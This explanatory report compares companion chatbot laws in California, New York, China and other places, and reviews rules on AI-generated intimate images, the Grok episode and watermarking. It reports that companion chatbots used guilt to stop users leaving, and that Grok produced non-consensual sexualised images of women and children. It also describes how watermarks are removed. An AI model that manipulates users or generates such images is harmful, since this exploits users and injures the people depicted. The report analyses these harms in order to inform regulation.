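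California and New York each have a companion chatbot law in force, and each has passed a second law to add to it. California's first law is SB 243 (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). Its second, SB 1119, adds far more detailed rules for children, most of which apply from 1 July 2027. It is also called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. New York's first law is Article 47 of its General Business Law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the second, Article 48, on 28 October 2026, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026).

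China released a draft of its measures on human-like interactive services on 27 December 2025, as Xinhua's *China seeks public feedback on draft rules for anthropomorphic AI services* (2025) reported. Five agencies published the final text on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July. The measures cover services for the public in mainland China that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication in continuing emotional interaction, according to a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa. A provider must assess the safety of its service and report to the provincial internet regulator before launch. It must do both again when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*.

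| Law | In force | What triggers the duties | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | January 2026 | Any user, with extra duties if the provider knows the user is a minor | Crisis protocol; for minors, an AI notice, break reminders and limits on sexual content |
| California SB 1119 | Mostly July 2027 | A user identified as a child, or every user if the provider doesn't determine ages | Time limits, parental controls, crisis response, limits on romance and flattery |
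| New York Article 47 | November 2025 | Any user of a companion chatbot | Crisis protocol; AI notice at the start and every three hours |
| New York Article 48 | January 2027 | Any user whom the provider has not established to be an adult | Ban on 12 "unsafe" features |
| Washington HB 2225 | January 2027 | Any user, with stricter rules for minors | AI notices, crisis protocol, ban on manipulating minors to keep them engaged |
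| Oregon SB 1546 | January 2027 | Any user, with stricter rules for minors | AI disclosure, crisis referral, break reminders for minors |
| China's measures | July 2026 | Offering the public continuing human-like emotional interaction | Safety assessment; no virtual partners or relatives for minors |

SB 1119 deletes the duties that SB 243 imposes when a provider knows a user is a minor. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, but most of the replacement duties start on 1 July 2027. Unless the legislature closes this gap, California children may go six months without the break reminders that SB 243 requires.

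### Telling users they are talking to a machine

Under SB 243, a provider must tell an adult that a companion chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise mistake it for a human, so an app that advertises "AI girlfriends" would probably never have to tell adults. The provider must always tell users it knows are minors. New York's Article 47 requires a notice for all users at the start of an interaction (this opening notice is not required more than once a day) and at least every three hours after that, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act requires a notice unless it would be obvious from the situation to a reasonably well-informed person that they are dealing with an AI.

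Since July 2026, Tennessee has prohibited AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

Telling people that they are talking to a machine can change their behaviour a great deal if they would otherwise believe it was human. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo et al., 2019) tested this with a chatbot that made sales calls to a financial company's customers. Telling customers at the start of the call that the caller was a machine cut purchases by almost 80%. But users of companion apps nearly always know they are talking to a machine, so a reminder gives them no new information.

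Knowing that a message came from AI doesn't necessarily weaken its influence. Gallegos and colleagues, in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), gave 1,601 Americans arguments about public policy. Most of those who saw an AI label believed it, but the arguments persuaded them about as much as everyone else.

A notice may also take away some of the comfort a chatbot gives. In *AI Can Help People Feel Heard, but an AI Label Diminishes This Impact* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak found that AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but that people felt less heard when they knew a reply came from an AI. US researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo have argued that repeated reminders could hurt isolated users by stressing that the one thing they confide in cannot care about them. Their argument draws on related research,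 and testing it would require an experiment on distressed users. A single clear notice at the start seems easy to justify, but there is a much weaker case for repeating it every three hours to someone who already knows they are talking to an AI.

### How age assurance works

Most of the stricter duties protect only minors, so the provider has to work out which users are minors. It can do this in three main ways.

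- **Document checks.** The user photographs a passport or driving licence, and usually takes a selfie that software compares with the picture. This gives an exact age, but some people have no suitable document, and a child may borrow one.
- **Face estimation.** Software estimates an age from a selfie or short video. It doesn't need to know who the person is, and a good system also checks that the camera sees a live face and not a photograph of somebody's father.
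- **Inference from behaviour.** The provider looks for signs of age in how someone uses an account. OpenAI began doing this on ChatGPT in January 2026, using signals such as the hours when an account is active and how long it has existed. Adults whom the system wrongly treats as minors can verify their age with a selfie.

Each age-check method makes two kinds of error, admitting minors and stopping adults. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, 10% of them minors, and its age check admits 5% of minors and stops 3% of adults. It admits 5,000 of the 100,000 minors and stops 27,000 of the 900,000 adults. Adults make up 22% of the 122,000 people it stops.

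When a product has fewer children, adults make up more of the people the same system stops. If 2% of the million users are minors, the system lets in only 1,000 of them but challenges 29,400 adults, who make up about 60% of everyone it stops. A provider can therefore truthfully say that its system catches 95% of minors even when most of the people it stops are adults.

A provider that estimates age from users' faces can admit fewer children if it asks more adults for further proof of age. In a 2024 evaluation of six algorithms, NIST found that the most accurate was wrong by an average of 3.1 years on visa-type photographs, compared with 4.3 years for the best algorithm in 2014. If errors of that size follow a bell curve, the software will estimate that about 40% of 17-year-olds are 18 or older. To reduce this error, a provider can admit without further checks only people who appear to be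 at least 25, much as some shops do for alcohol. About 2% of 17-year-olds would then pass, but 78% of 22-year-olds would need a second check, probably with a document.

Australia's government-funded Age Assurance Technology Trial, which reported in 2025, concluded that age assurance could be private, effective and efficient. It also found that face estimation was generally about 92% accurate for people aged 18 or over, but less accurate for people within two or three years of 16, so some errors near the age limit were inevitable. Averages can also hide differences between groups. NIST found that the face estimation algorithms it tested nearly always made larger errors on women's faces than on men's.

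Neither evaluation can show the error rates of a particular chatbot's age check. A 15-year-old has little reason to cheat in a trial, but at home may use a VPN or have an older brother do the face scan.

### What counts as a sufficient age check

eSafety, which does not accept a typed-in age, sets no minimum accuracy for the alternatives. A provider must also consider whether the effect on privacy is proportionate to the safety objective, as eSafety explained when it registered the codes. Any minimum would have to cover both errors, since a provider could easily catch every minor by stopping everybody.

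Under New York's Article 48, a provider may not offer the banned features to anyone until it has used an acceptable method to establish that the user is not a minor (New York State Senate, *S. 9051--B*, 2026). The law firm Fox Rothschild contrasts this with most companion chatbot laws, which protect a minor only if the provider knows or has reason to believe that the user is one. In New York, the provider may take a user's word that they are under 18, but not that they are an adult. It must also offer at least two methods of establishing age, one of which either doesn't require government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the provider.

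California's law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires a provider to first use the age signal that another California statute requires operating systems and app stores to send. The signal comes from an age entered when someone sets up an account, and the statute does not require proof. This works reasonably well if a parent sets up a child's phone, but badly if the child does, because every app on the phone may then receive the same wrong age. If no signal is available, the provider must use the age determination required by California's law on addictive social media feeds.

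A California provider can avoid determining users' ages by giving everyone the protections for children. It would then have to limit adults to two hours a day until it actually knew they were adults, which few companies are likely to want.

### Limits on sexual content for minors

SB 243 restricts sexual content for minors less than its purpose might suggest. A provider that knows a user is a minor must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. Purely fictional erotic role-play in text could fall outside both limits.

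The later laws close most of this gap. SB 1119 requires reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from engaging in obscene material with a child or expressing romantic interest, even without sexual content. New York's Article 48 bans output that describes sexually explicit conduct, so it clearly covers text, as Australia's codes do.

China's measures bar providers from offering minors virtual partners, virtual relatives or similar intimate relationships, and require a guardian's consent for other human-like services offered to children under 14, according to a commentary on the Chinese news site Huanqiu. The ban on virtual relatives goes further than most American rules and would apply even to a chatbot that plays a grandmother and never mentions sex.

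These limits depend heavily on age assurance. The Huanqiu commentary cites media investigations that found many apps' modes for minors were largely a formality, because the apps did not require identity checks and teenagers could easily bypass the modes. These findings predate the measures, so they do not reflect the rules' effects.

### Detecting suicide risk and referring users to help

SB 243 bars providers from letting a companion chatbot talk to anyone, adult or child, unless they have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. They must publish the protocol, and it must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. New York's Article 47 requires "reasonable efforts" to detect and address expressions of suicidal thoughts, according to New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025). All the state companion laws that MultiState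 compared include a similar duty. Connecticut and Rhode Island extend it to threats against other people, and Georgia and Washington extend it to self-harm related to eating disorders.

A classifier scores each message or the whole conversation. If the score passes a threshold, the product shows a crisis line number, such as 988 in the US, and may switch to a more cautious model. A filter that looks for phrases such as "kill myself" would miss someone who says they lost their job and asks which bridges are highest. SB 243 requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts, which the law firm ZwillGen reads as suggesting that simple keyword filtering will not be enough.

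Even a good classifier for detecting users in crisis will raise many false alarms, because these users are a small share of the total. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning, which would be 1,500 people in a million. A classifier that detected 95% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 1,425 people who were at risk and 9,985 who were not, so only about one flag in eight would be correct.

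Mistaken flags are tolerable if they only put a helpline number on the screen, but not if every flag leads to a call to a parent or the police. A provider therefore needs a much higher threshold for making such a call. SB 1119 follows this logic by requiring referral to a crisis service as a general part of the protocol, but further action only for a "credible and imminent threat".

When a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, California's statute lets the provider choose between two responses. It can notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, if this doesn't risk serious harm to the child, or give the child a quick way to connect to a helpline. The provider has to notify a parent, where practicable, if it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’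 social media*, described a stricter rule, reporting that providers will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

### Whether crisis referrals help

Evidence on crisis lines is fairly encouraging. In a 2007 evaluation of US hotlines, Gould and colleagues found that suicidal callers were less distressed and less intent on dying at the end of a call than at the beginning. The study had no comparison group, so some callers might have improved without the call.

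Showing someone a helpline number is easier than getting them to call it. *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?* (Cheng and Yom-Tov, 2019) examined searches on Bing and Google in four places. People who saw a helpline notice were no less likely to search for suicide-related information again. This does not support the idea that showing a number is enough, although the notices may still help, because someone could call the number and still search later.

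The way a product refers people to crisis services seems to affect whether they use them. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) ran a randomized trial on Koko, an online peer support service that used machine learning to identify people in crisis. Some users received the usual list of crisis services. Others also went through a short automated exchange about common reasons for not using them, such as fear of what would happen during a call. The second group was 23% more likely to report having used a service. The trial relied on users' own reports over a short period and did not measure suicide attempts, but a chatbot could adopt the same method at little cost.

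A badly timed referral can also do harm. Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024) interviewed 19 people who had used generative AI for their mental health. Many described it as a refuge, but some found its safety responses upsetting when they were vulnerable, because the chatbot stopped responding to what they said and gave scripted advice. Interviews with 19 volunteers cannot show how common this is, but they do suggest that a chatbot should give the helpline number and carefully continue the conversation instead of ending it.

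From July 2027, SB 243 will require providers to report each year how many referrals they made. The count will be hard to interpret because a rise could mean that more users were in distress, that the classifier had improved or that it had become oversensitive. The count also won't show how many people contacted a helpline.

### Break reminders and time limits

Every state companion law in MultiState's comparison requires periodic reminders, but the intervals differ:

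- Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York and Rhode Island require one every three hours for all users.
- California, Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon require one every three hours for minors only.
- Connecticut and Washington require one every three hours for adults and every hour for minors.

In some states, the reminder only has to tell users that the chatbot is not human. California's SB 243 also requires the reminder to suggest a break. China's draft proposed a pop-up after two hours of continuous use, asking users to pause. A child who talks to a companion chatbot six times a day for 50 minutes each time would not reach any of the American reminder intervals.

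The closest real-world evidence comes from online gambling, where companies have tested similar messages on large numbers of people. Auer and Griffiths (2015) studied a pop-up that appeared after 1,000 consecutive slot machine games. Fewer than 1% of sessions ended when gamblers saw a simple message. A version with information about other players' habits and common false beliefs roughly doubled this to about 1.4%. People who have played 1,000 games in a row may be unusually hard to interrupt, and the same may be true of people who have talked to a chatbot for three hours.

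Firm limits may do more than reminders. By default, SB 1119 limits children to one hour per session and two hours a day across all of a provider's companion chatbots. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song gave adults a tool for limiting their own time on certain phone apps, and it reduced their use of those apps by about 16%. But these adults had chosen their own limits, and a 15-year-old who did not choose the limit may move to another product.

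China's experience with video games gives another reason for caution. In 2019 the government limited minors to 90 minutes of online play on most days. Zendle and colleagues (2023) analysed more than seven billion hours of playtime and found no credible evidence that heavy play had fallen afterwards. Their data did not separate minors from adults, so the study could have missed a drop among children.

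Since safety training can become less effective in long conversations, session limits could also make each conversation safer, even if the child starts another one later. This works only if the new conversation doesn't carry over the old one. Under SB 1119, memory of past conversations is also off by default.

### Parental controls

Under SB 1119, only a parent can change a child's default settings for time limits, memory and notifications. Parents must also be able to block all access for a child under 16. If no parent has linked an account, the defaults remain. This is sensible because it protects children whose families never open the settings.

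Many families never use parental controls. In January 2024 Snap's chief executive told the US Senate that about 200,000 parents used Snapchat's supervision tools, while the app had some 20 million teenage users in the United States. SB 1119 requires providers to promote their controls and, from 2028, to test every two years whether children and parents can find and use them.

Parental controls can also reveal a teenager's secrets to their parents. Some secrets that gay and bisexual teenagers tell chatbots, for example, could put them in danger if their family found out. California's exception for notifications that risk serious harm helps, but the provider has to judge that risk without knowing much about the family. SB 1119 also requires the provider to tell children with linked accounts that a parent may be notified. This is fair to the children, but some may then say less when they most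 need help.

### Bans on designs that encourage dependence

According to Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026), Oregon's and Washington's chatbot laws extend regulation to design and to methods of increasing engagement. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027 (Mayer Brown, *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws*, 2026). Washington prohibits "manipulative engagement techniques" with minors, such as building a romantic bond or asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going (IAPP, *As chatbots go mainstream new laws proliferate*).

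SB 1119 requires providers to take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from discouraging breaks, claiming a special understanding of the child, praising the child out of proportion to the context or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. China's measures prohibit content for minors that could trigger extreme emotional responses or promote harmful habits, according to China Daily.

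New York's Article 48 is the broadest of the American laws discussed here. Its 12 banned features include flattery, statements that present themselves as the chatbot's personal opinions, and any suggestion of a personal relationship with the user. The law covers almost any generative AI system that holds a conversation, including ChatGPT as well as companion apps. It exempts customer service products and research or technical tools, but only if they cannot respond on other subjects.

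Companies do use some of these techniques. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 goodbyes from users of popular companion apps. In more than a third, the chatbot tried to delay the user, for instance with guilt or hints of something they would miss. In experiments with adults, such replies increased the number of messages people sent after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. People often stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. A ban would therefore remove a tactic that measurably changes behaviour, but the experiments did not test whether it would also make anyone less lonely or dependent.

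Flattery is harder to define. "Well done, that's a good start" could be encouragement or sycophancy, depending on the quality of the essay being praised. California's test is whether praise is disproportionate, so a court must at least consider the context, while New York bans flattery without qualification.

New York's rule on memory could make a chatbot less safe. It bars providers from using information about a minor's mental health that they learned in an earlier session or more than 12 hours ago. If a girl describes a suicide plan on Monday and asks on Tuesday how many tablets are in a packet, the chatbot would apparently have to ignore the plan when it responds. California avoids this problem by excluding information needed for a child's safety from its definition of memory.

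### Privacy, free speech and access to help

Age assurance creates records that thieves want. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that hackers had breached a contractor and might have obtained images of identity documents that about 70,000 users had submitted in appeals about their age. A similar leak from a companion app could be worse, because it might link users' names to their sexual fantasies or suicidal thoughts.

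New York requires companies to delete age-check data immediately after the check and bans other uses of it. This reduces the privacy risk considerably if companies and their contractors comply. An independent service could reduce it further by checking a person's age and telling the chatbot company only that the person is over 18. Estimating age from behaviour spares most users from showing documents, but the company has to analyse how they use the product, which some people may find more intrusive than taking a selfie.

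The free speech objection is stronger against some duties than others. In 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check ages, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, so age checks for sexual content have a good chance of surviving in court. But the ruling concerned material that is obscene for minors, so it gives much less support to a law that stops a chatbot from offering a 17-year-old an opinion about a novel.

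The New York bill lets providers offer minors a chatbot without the banned features. The Business Council of New York State therefore overstated the bill's effect when it said the bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools, an argument reported in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. But excluding minors may be the cheapest way to comply if a company can't reliably remove flattery from a model, because each violation can cost up to $25,000. Supporters of the law say that it regulates how a company designs a product, and that children remain free to read and say what they like. US courts have not settled how far a chatbot's replies count as protected speech.

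Excluding teenagers could also cut some of them off from help. A boy who is afraid to tell his parents that he is being abused may find it easier to tell a chatbot first. SB 1119 expressly allows age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect, bullying and other unsafe circumstances, and it requires providers to stop chatbots from discouraging children from talking to a suitable adult. OpenAI supported the bill, saying it combined strong protections with "continued access to useful AI tools". New York's law has no equivalent exception and bans unprompted questions about a minor's emotions that go beyond a direct response. A chatbot might therefore not ask a child whether he is all right, even if a conversation about homework contained signs of abuse. The attorney general could clarify in regulations that such a question is allowed.

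## Rules for generated images, audio and video

A fake nude image mostly harms the person it depicts, who may never have used the product that made it, whereas helpline notices and time limits protect the person using a chatbot. The UK, the EU and the US forbid fake intimate images and child sexual abuse images, while rules on most other synthetic media require only a label.

Deceptive media and fake nudes call for different rules because they do harm in different ways. A scam call that uses a cloned voice to ask a grandmother for money works only if she believes the voice is real, so a label would defeat it if she noticed it. A label does almost nothing for a girl whose classmates are sharing a fake nude of her, because they may already know it is fake. A ban on all synthetic media would also prevent its many legitimate uses, including dubbing, satire and special effects.

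Labels work only if the people who make the media cooperate, and fraudsters won't, so other laws have to deal with fraud. In February 2024, for example, the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that using cloned voices in automated phone calls is illegal without the consent of the person called.

### Bans on fake intimate images and the tools that make them

In the UK, it is a crime to share an intimate image of someone without their consent, even if the image is AI-generated. Ofcom notes that creating or requesting such an image has also been a crime since 6 February 2026. Someone who makes a fake nude of a colleague can therefore be prosecuted even if they never share it. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 adds offences covering the tools used to make these images. In February, the government announced that it would also use the Act to give platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image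 after a victim reports it. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added a ban to the EU's AI Act that took effect on 2 December 2026. The ban covers child sexual abuse material and realistic images, video or audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A company may not offer a product in the EU if its purpose is to generate such material. It also may not offer one whose design makes such material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" unless the product has reasonable and adequate safeguards.

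The rule on foreseeable outcomes matters most for general-purpose image generators, whose makers can truthfully say they never intended anyone to make fake nudes. The European Parliament and Council list safeguards that could count, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. The safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. If users get around them, the company must respond. The law doesn't define how many failures are too many, so companies face much the same uncertainty as they do over Australia's "immaterial" risk.

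The EU ban does not cover most people who use these tools, because it forbids use only by a "deployer", and the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. If a teenager makes a fake nude of a classmate with AI, national criminal law applies instead. A 2024 directive gives EU countries until June 2027 to make it a crime to produce such fakes and share them publicly where this is likely to cause serious harm. The EU has no fixed removal deadline like the UK's 48 hours, but under the Digital Services Act, a platform that learns of illegal content must act "expeditiously" or risk liability for it.

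In the US, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent, including realistic fakes. Since May 2026, platforms that mainly carry users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Act does not ban nudification tools or the private making of a fake image of an adult. Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation object that platforms with only two days to decide will tend to delete any image someone complains about, even a lawful one. This is a real drawback, but a slower process would seriously harm victims, because copies of an image spread within hours.

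Each of these laws covers only images that meet its definition of "intimate". The EU ban does not cover a realistic picture of someone partly undressed if no intimate parts show, and the US law has a similar limit, so a fake picture of a woman in a bikini is normally outside both. The UK offences are broader and can cover a picture of someone wearing only underwear.

### The first day of the EU ban

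Nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still online in the EU on 2 December, according to research commissioned by Green members of the European Parliament and reported in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The sites had more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, including over six million from the EU. Only one site, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have been taken down.

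One day is too short to judge a ban, but the result illustrates a problem for regulators, which is that a site whose operators hide abroad has little reason to obey a European law. Regulators can put more pressure on the companies that help users find these tools. The European Commission has formally asked Apple, Google and Meta how they are preventing the tools' spread. Australia has had some success acting directly against a provider. After eSafety formally warned a UK-based company in 2025, the company withdrew its nudification services from Australia, where they had been receiving about 100,000 visits a month. According to eSafety's *Fact sheet* (2024), some of these apps count as high impact services under Australia's standard on unlawful material.

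The precise scope of the EU ban is also unsettled. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. Companies therefore have to obey the ban before they know exactly how the Commission will interpret it.

### Testing for images that nobody may make

If a developer tests whether its model can generate child sexual abuse images by asking for one, and the model produces one, the tester has committed a serious crime. The developer can instead test separately whether the model produces adult nudity and whether it produces ordinary pictures of children. A model that does both can probably combine them, but this indirect test doesn't show whether the safeguards would stop someone who tried to generate abuse images.

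In the UK, the Crime and Policing Act gets around this by letting ministers authorise AI developers and child protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce abuse images, extreme pornography and fake intimate images. When the government proposed the change in November 2025, it promised safeguards to stop the test images leaking and to support the people who have to look at them. The NSPCC, a children's charity, welcomed the plan but wanted testing to be compulsory. This is a good objection, because companies whose models need testing least are probably the most likely to volunteer.

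EU law is less definite. The European Parliament and Council wrote that the ban should not prevent legitimate red-teaming to check whether a system complies, but only in the explanatory part of the law. The exception itself applies only where national law provides a defence, so a tester may be safe in one EU country and at risk of prosecution in another.

### What Grok allowed

The largest known episode of this kind involved xAI's chatbot Grok, which is part of Elon Musk's social network X. In late December 2025, X made it easy for users to have Grok edit any posted picture. A user could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly under her picture. The same requests worked on photographs of children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that users also had Grok show children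 in sexualised positions and sometimes suffering physical harm.

Three groups of researchers and journalists estimated the scale, and their figures differ mainly because they counted different things.

- AI Forensics, a European research group, collected 50,000 tweets mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. It found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people presented as women (Computer Weekly). This is a share, not a total.
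- The New York Times estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, about 41% of all the images it posted.
- The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children.

The Center took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok had posted between 29 December and 8 January. It used an AI tool to find the sexualised ones and checked by hand those that seemed to show children. It found 101 of these, about 0.5% of the sample, which suggests a total of about 23,000. With only 101 cases, sampling error alone means the true number could be between roughly 19,000 and 28,000.

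Vergnolle describes the 23,000 images as child sexual abuse material, but the Center's "sexualised" category also included people in underwear or swimwear, so some of the images may have been legal. The Center didn't examine the original photographs or the users' requests, so it could not tell how many of the three million images had been made without consent. Even if only a small fraction were illegal, that would be a very large number for 11 days.

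Grok's team responsible for preventing major harms had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents that Vergnolle cites from press reports. One estimate is that Grok had 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. Thin safeguards are easier to excuse at Nomi, the companion app, which had only seven employees.

### What X changed

On 9 January 2026, X limited image generation by Grok's public account to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of images but left the feature available to anyone who paid, and the UK prime minister's office called the change insulting to victims. About five days later, X said it had stopped the account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. It also said Grok would stop "undressing" real people in places where this is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery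 risk* (2026). Ofcom called the changes a "welcome development" but continued its investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*.

Reuters reporters then tested the Grok chatbot directly. They uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and colleagues and asked for sexualised versions, often warning that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January. The number of tests was small, but a 67% compliance rate after two rounds of announced fixes is hard to attribute to chance. The flood of sexualised images on X's public pages had largely stopped by then, so X seems to have fixed the publicly visible part of the problem.

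### What regulators did

Governments in Asia acted fastest. On 2 January, India's technology ministry gave X 72 hours to explain what it was doing, and X later blocked about 3,500 posts and deleted more than 600 accounts. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia blocked it the next day, and the Philippines soon followed. All three restored access by early February after X gave assurances. A block stops the harm at once, but it also cuts off everyone using the product for other purposes and produces no finding about what went wrong.

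California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January and two days later ordered xAI to stop creating and distributing illegal sexual images. In Australia, eSafety asked X about its safeguards and assessed the complaints it had received. Early in January, it said the images of children it had reviewed did not meet the legal threshold for child sexual exploitation material. As with the definition of "intimate", an image can be degrading to a child and still fall outside the category that gives a regulator its strongest powers.

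In the UK, Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. It could not do the same over illegal images that people made in the separate Grok app because of a gap in the Online Safety Act. The Information Commissioner's Office opened its own investigation into X and xAI on 3 February. Ofcom says this investigation covers whether the companies used personal data lawfully and whether they built in safeguards against harmful manipulated images.

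Ofcom's investigation into X was still open at its last update on 14 October. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that the regulator also found that, in certain circumstances, users who had not proved their age could see pornography behind X's age gates. X fixed this immediately. Ofcom then set aside the duties on children's safety, without making a finding, to concentrate on illegal content. After nine months, it had not issued a provisional decision, which must come before any fine.

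The European Commission opened its investigation on 26 January, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which leads on X under EU privacy law, followed in February. Vergnolle, writing on 3 December, treats the Commission's case as still pending. She found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk. In one report, X acknowledged that offenders work hard to evade controls on child sexual abuse material but still classed its spread as a "low risk item". As she reads the law, Grok was either part of X or one of its "related systems", so X should have assessed it.

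Vergnolle also asks whether Europe needed a new ban or only needed to enforce its existing rules vigorously. The Grok case partly supports relying on enforcement, since the Digital Services Act already required X to assess and reduce the risk. But that Act's heaviest duties apply only to very large services, and most nudification sites are small, whereas the AI Act's ban applies to products of any size. Neither law would have dealt easily with the bikini pictures, which were probably the most common kind.

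### Labels, metadata and watermarks

Companies can mark synthetic media in three ways, and each mark can be lost.

A **visible label** is a caption or logo on a picture, or a spoken notice in a recording. People need no special software to understand it, but anyone can crop it out, and free tools can paint over a logo in a video.

**Metadata** is information stored in a file alongside the picture or sound. The best-known system, Content Credentials, records which tool made the file and adds a digital signature. If someone alters the picture, the signature no longer matches. But a screenshot creates a new file without the record, and many platforms strip metadata from uploads, so a missing record doesn't show that a picture is real.

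A **watermark** is a hidden pattern in the content itself. An image generator can slightly change the brightness of thousands of pixels in a pattern set by a secret key. No single change is visible or proves anything, but a detector with the key can check whether the changes together match the pattern. Because the pattern is spread across the picture, it can survive cropping and compression that would destroy a label or metadata. To remove it, someone can add enough random noise to hide the pattern, then have another AI model rebuild a clean picture. If a developer releases its model for anyone to download, users can sometimes switch off the watermark in the code.

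### Who has to label what

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Products on the market before that date had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. China's measures took effect on 1 September 2025, and India's amended rules on 20 February 2026. The UK has only set up a taskforce to recommend how to present and label AI content. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport announced the taskforce, chaired by Professor John Collomosse, on 8 December 2026.

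| | The product's provider | People who publish the content | Platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Adds a machine-readable mark | Must label deepfakes, unless the use is personal | No general duty under Article 50 |
| China | Adds a visible or audible label in many cases, and metadata | Must declare AI content | Must check for marks and add labels |
| India | Adds a prominent label and, where feasible, permanent metadata | Must declare AI content on large platforms | Large ones must verify the declarations |
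| UK | No general duty yet | No general duty yet | No general duty yet |

China's rules are the most detailed. The text of a label on a picture must be at least 5% as high as the picture's shortest side. An audio label can be a spoken notice or a rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code. Platforms must label uploads according to how strong the evidence is that they are AI-generated. They label a file as AI-generated if its metadata identifies it as such, as possibly AI-generated if only the user says it is, and as suspected AI-generated if the platform only detects signs of AI. Using three labels is more honest than using one, because it tells viewers how sure the platform is.

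India's draft rules would have required a label covering at least 10% of an image. The government dropped that figure after companies objected, and the final rules require only that the label be prominent. They also cut the deadline for removing content after a government or court order from 36 hours to three. The shorter deadline has drawn objections on free speech grounds because it leaves very little time to consider whether an order is lawful.

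The EU's rules require less of platforms and include a large exception for private individuals. Article 50 doesn't require someone who posts a fake video of a politician for fun to label it, though the company whose product made the video must mark the file as AI-generated. A professional publisher must disclose a deepfake in an obviously artistic or satirical work, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The Digital Services Act may still require very large platforms to label deepfakes to reduce systemic risk.

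### How reliable the marks are

Before the EU rules applied in August 2026, most providers did not mark their output well. *Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found that 38% had adequate machine-readable marking and 18% had visible labels for deepfakes. Both figures should have risen since the rules took effect.

Platforms often fail to pass on the marks that identify content as AI-generated. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look. The same year, the publication Indicator posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on several platforms, which correctly labelled about 30% of them.

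Watermarks resist ordinary editing much better than deliberate attacks. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (2023), Zhao and colleagues tried to remove watermarks by adding noise to an image and then rebuilding it. This worked against one robust watermark 93% to 99% of the time, while simpler attacks worked at most 3% of the time. Audio watermarks are no safer. Wen and colleagues (2025) tested nine methods against many kinds of distortion, and none survived them all.

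When a file has no mark, a platform has to rely on software that looks for signs of AI. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested freely available detectors on deepfakes that had circulated online in 2024. The detectors scored 45% to 50% lower on a standard measure of accuracy than they had on older test sets. China's "suspected" labels depend on this kind of detection, so some of them will be wrong.

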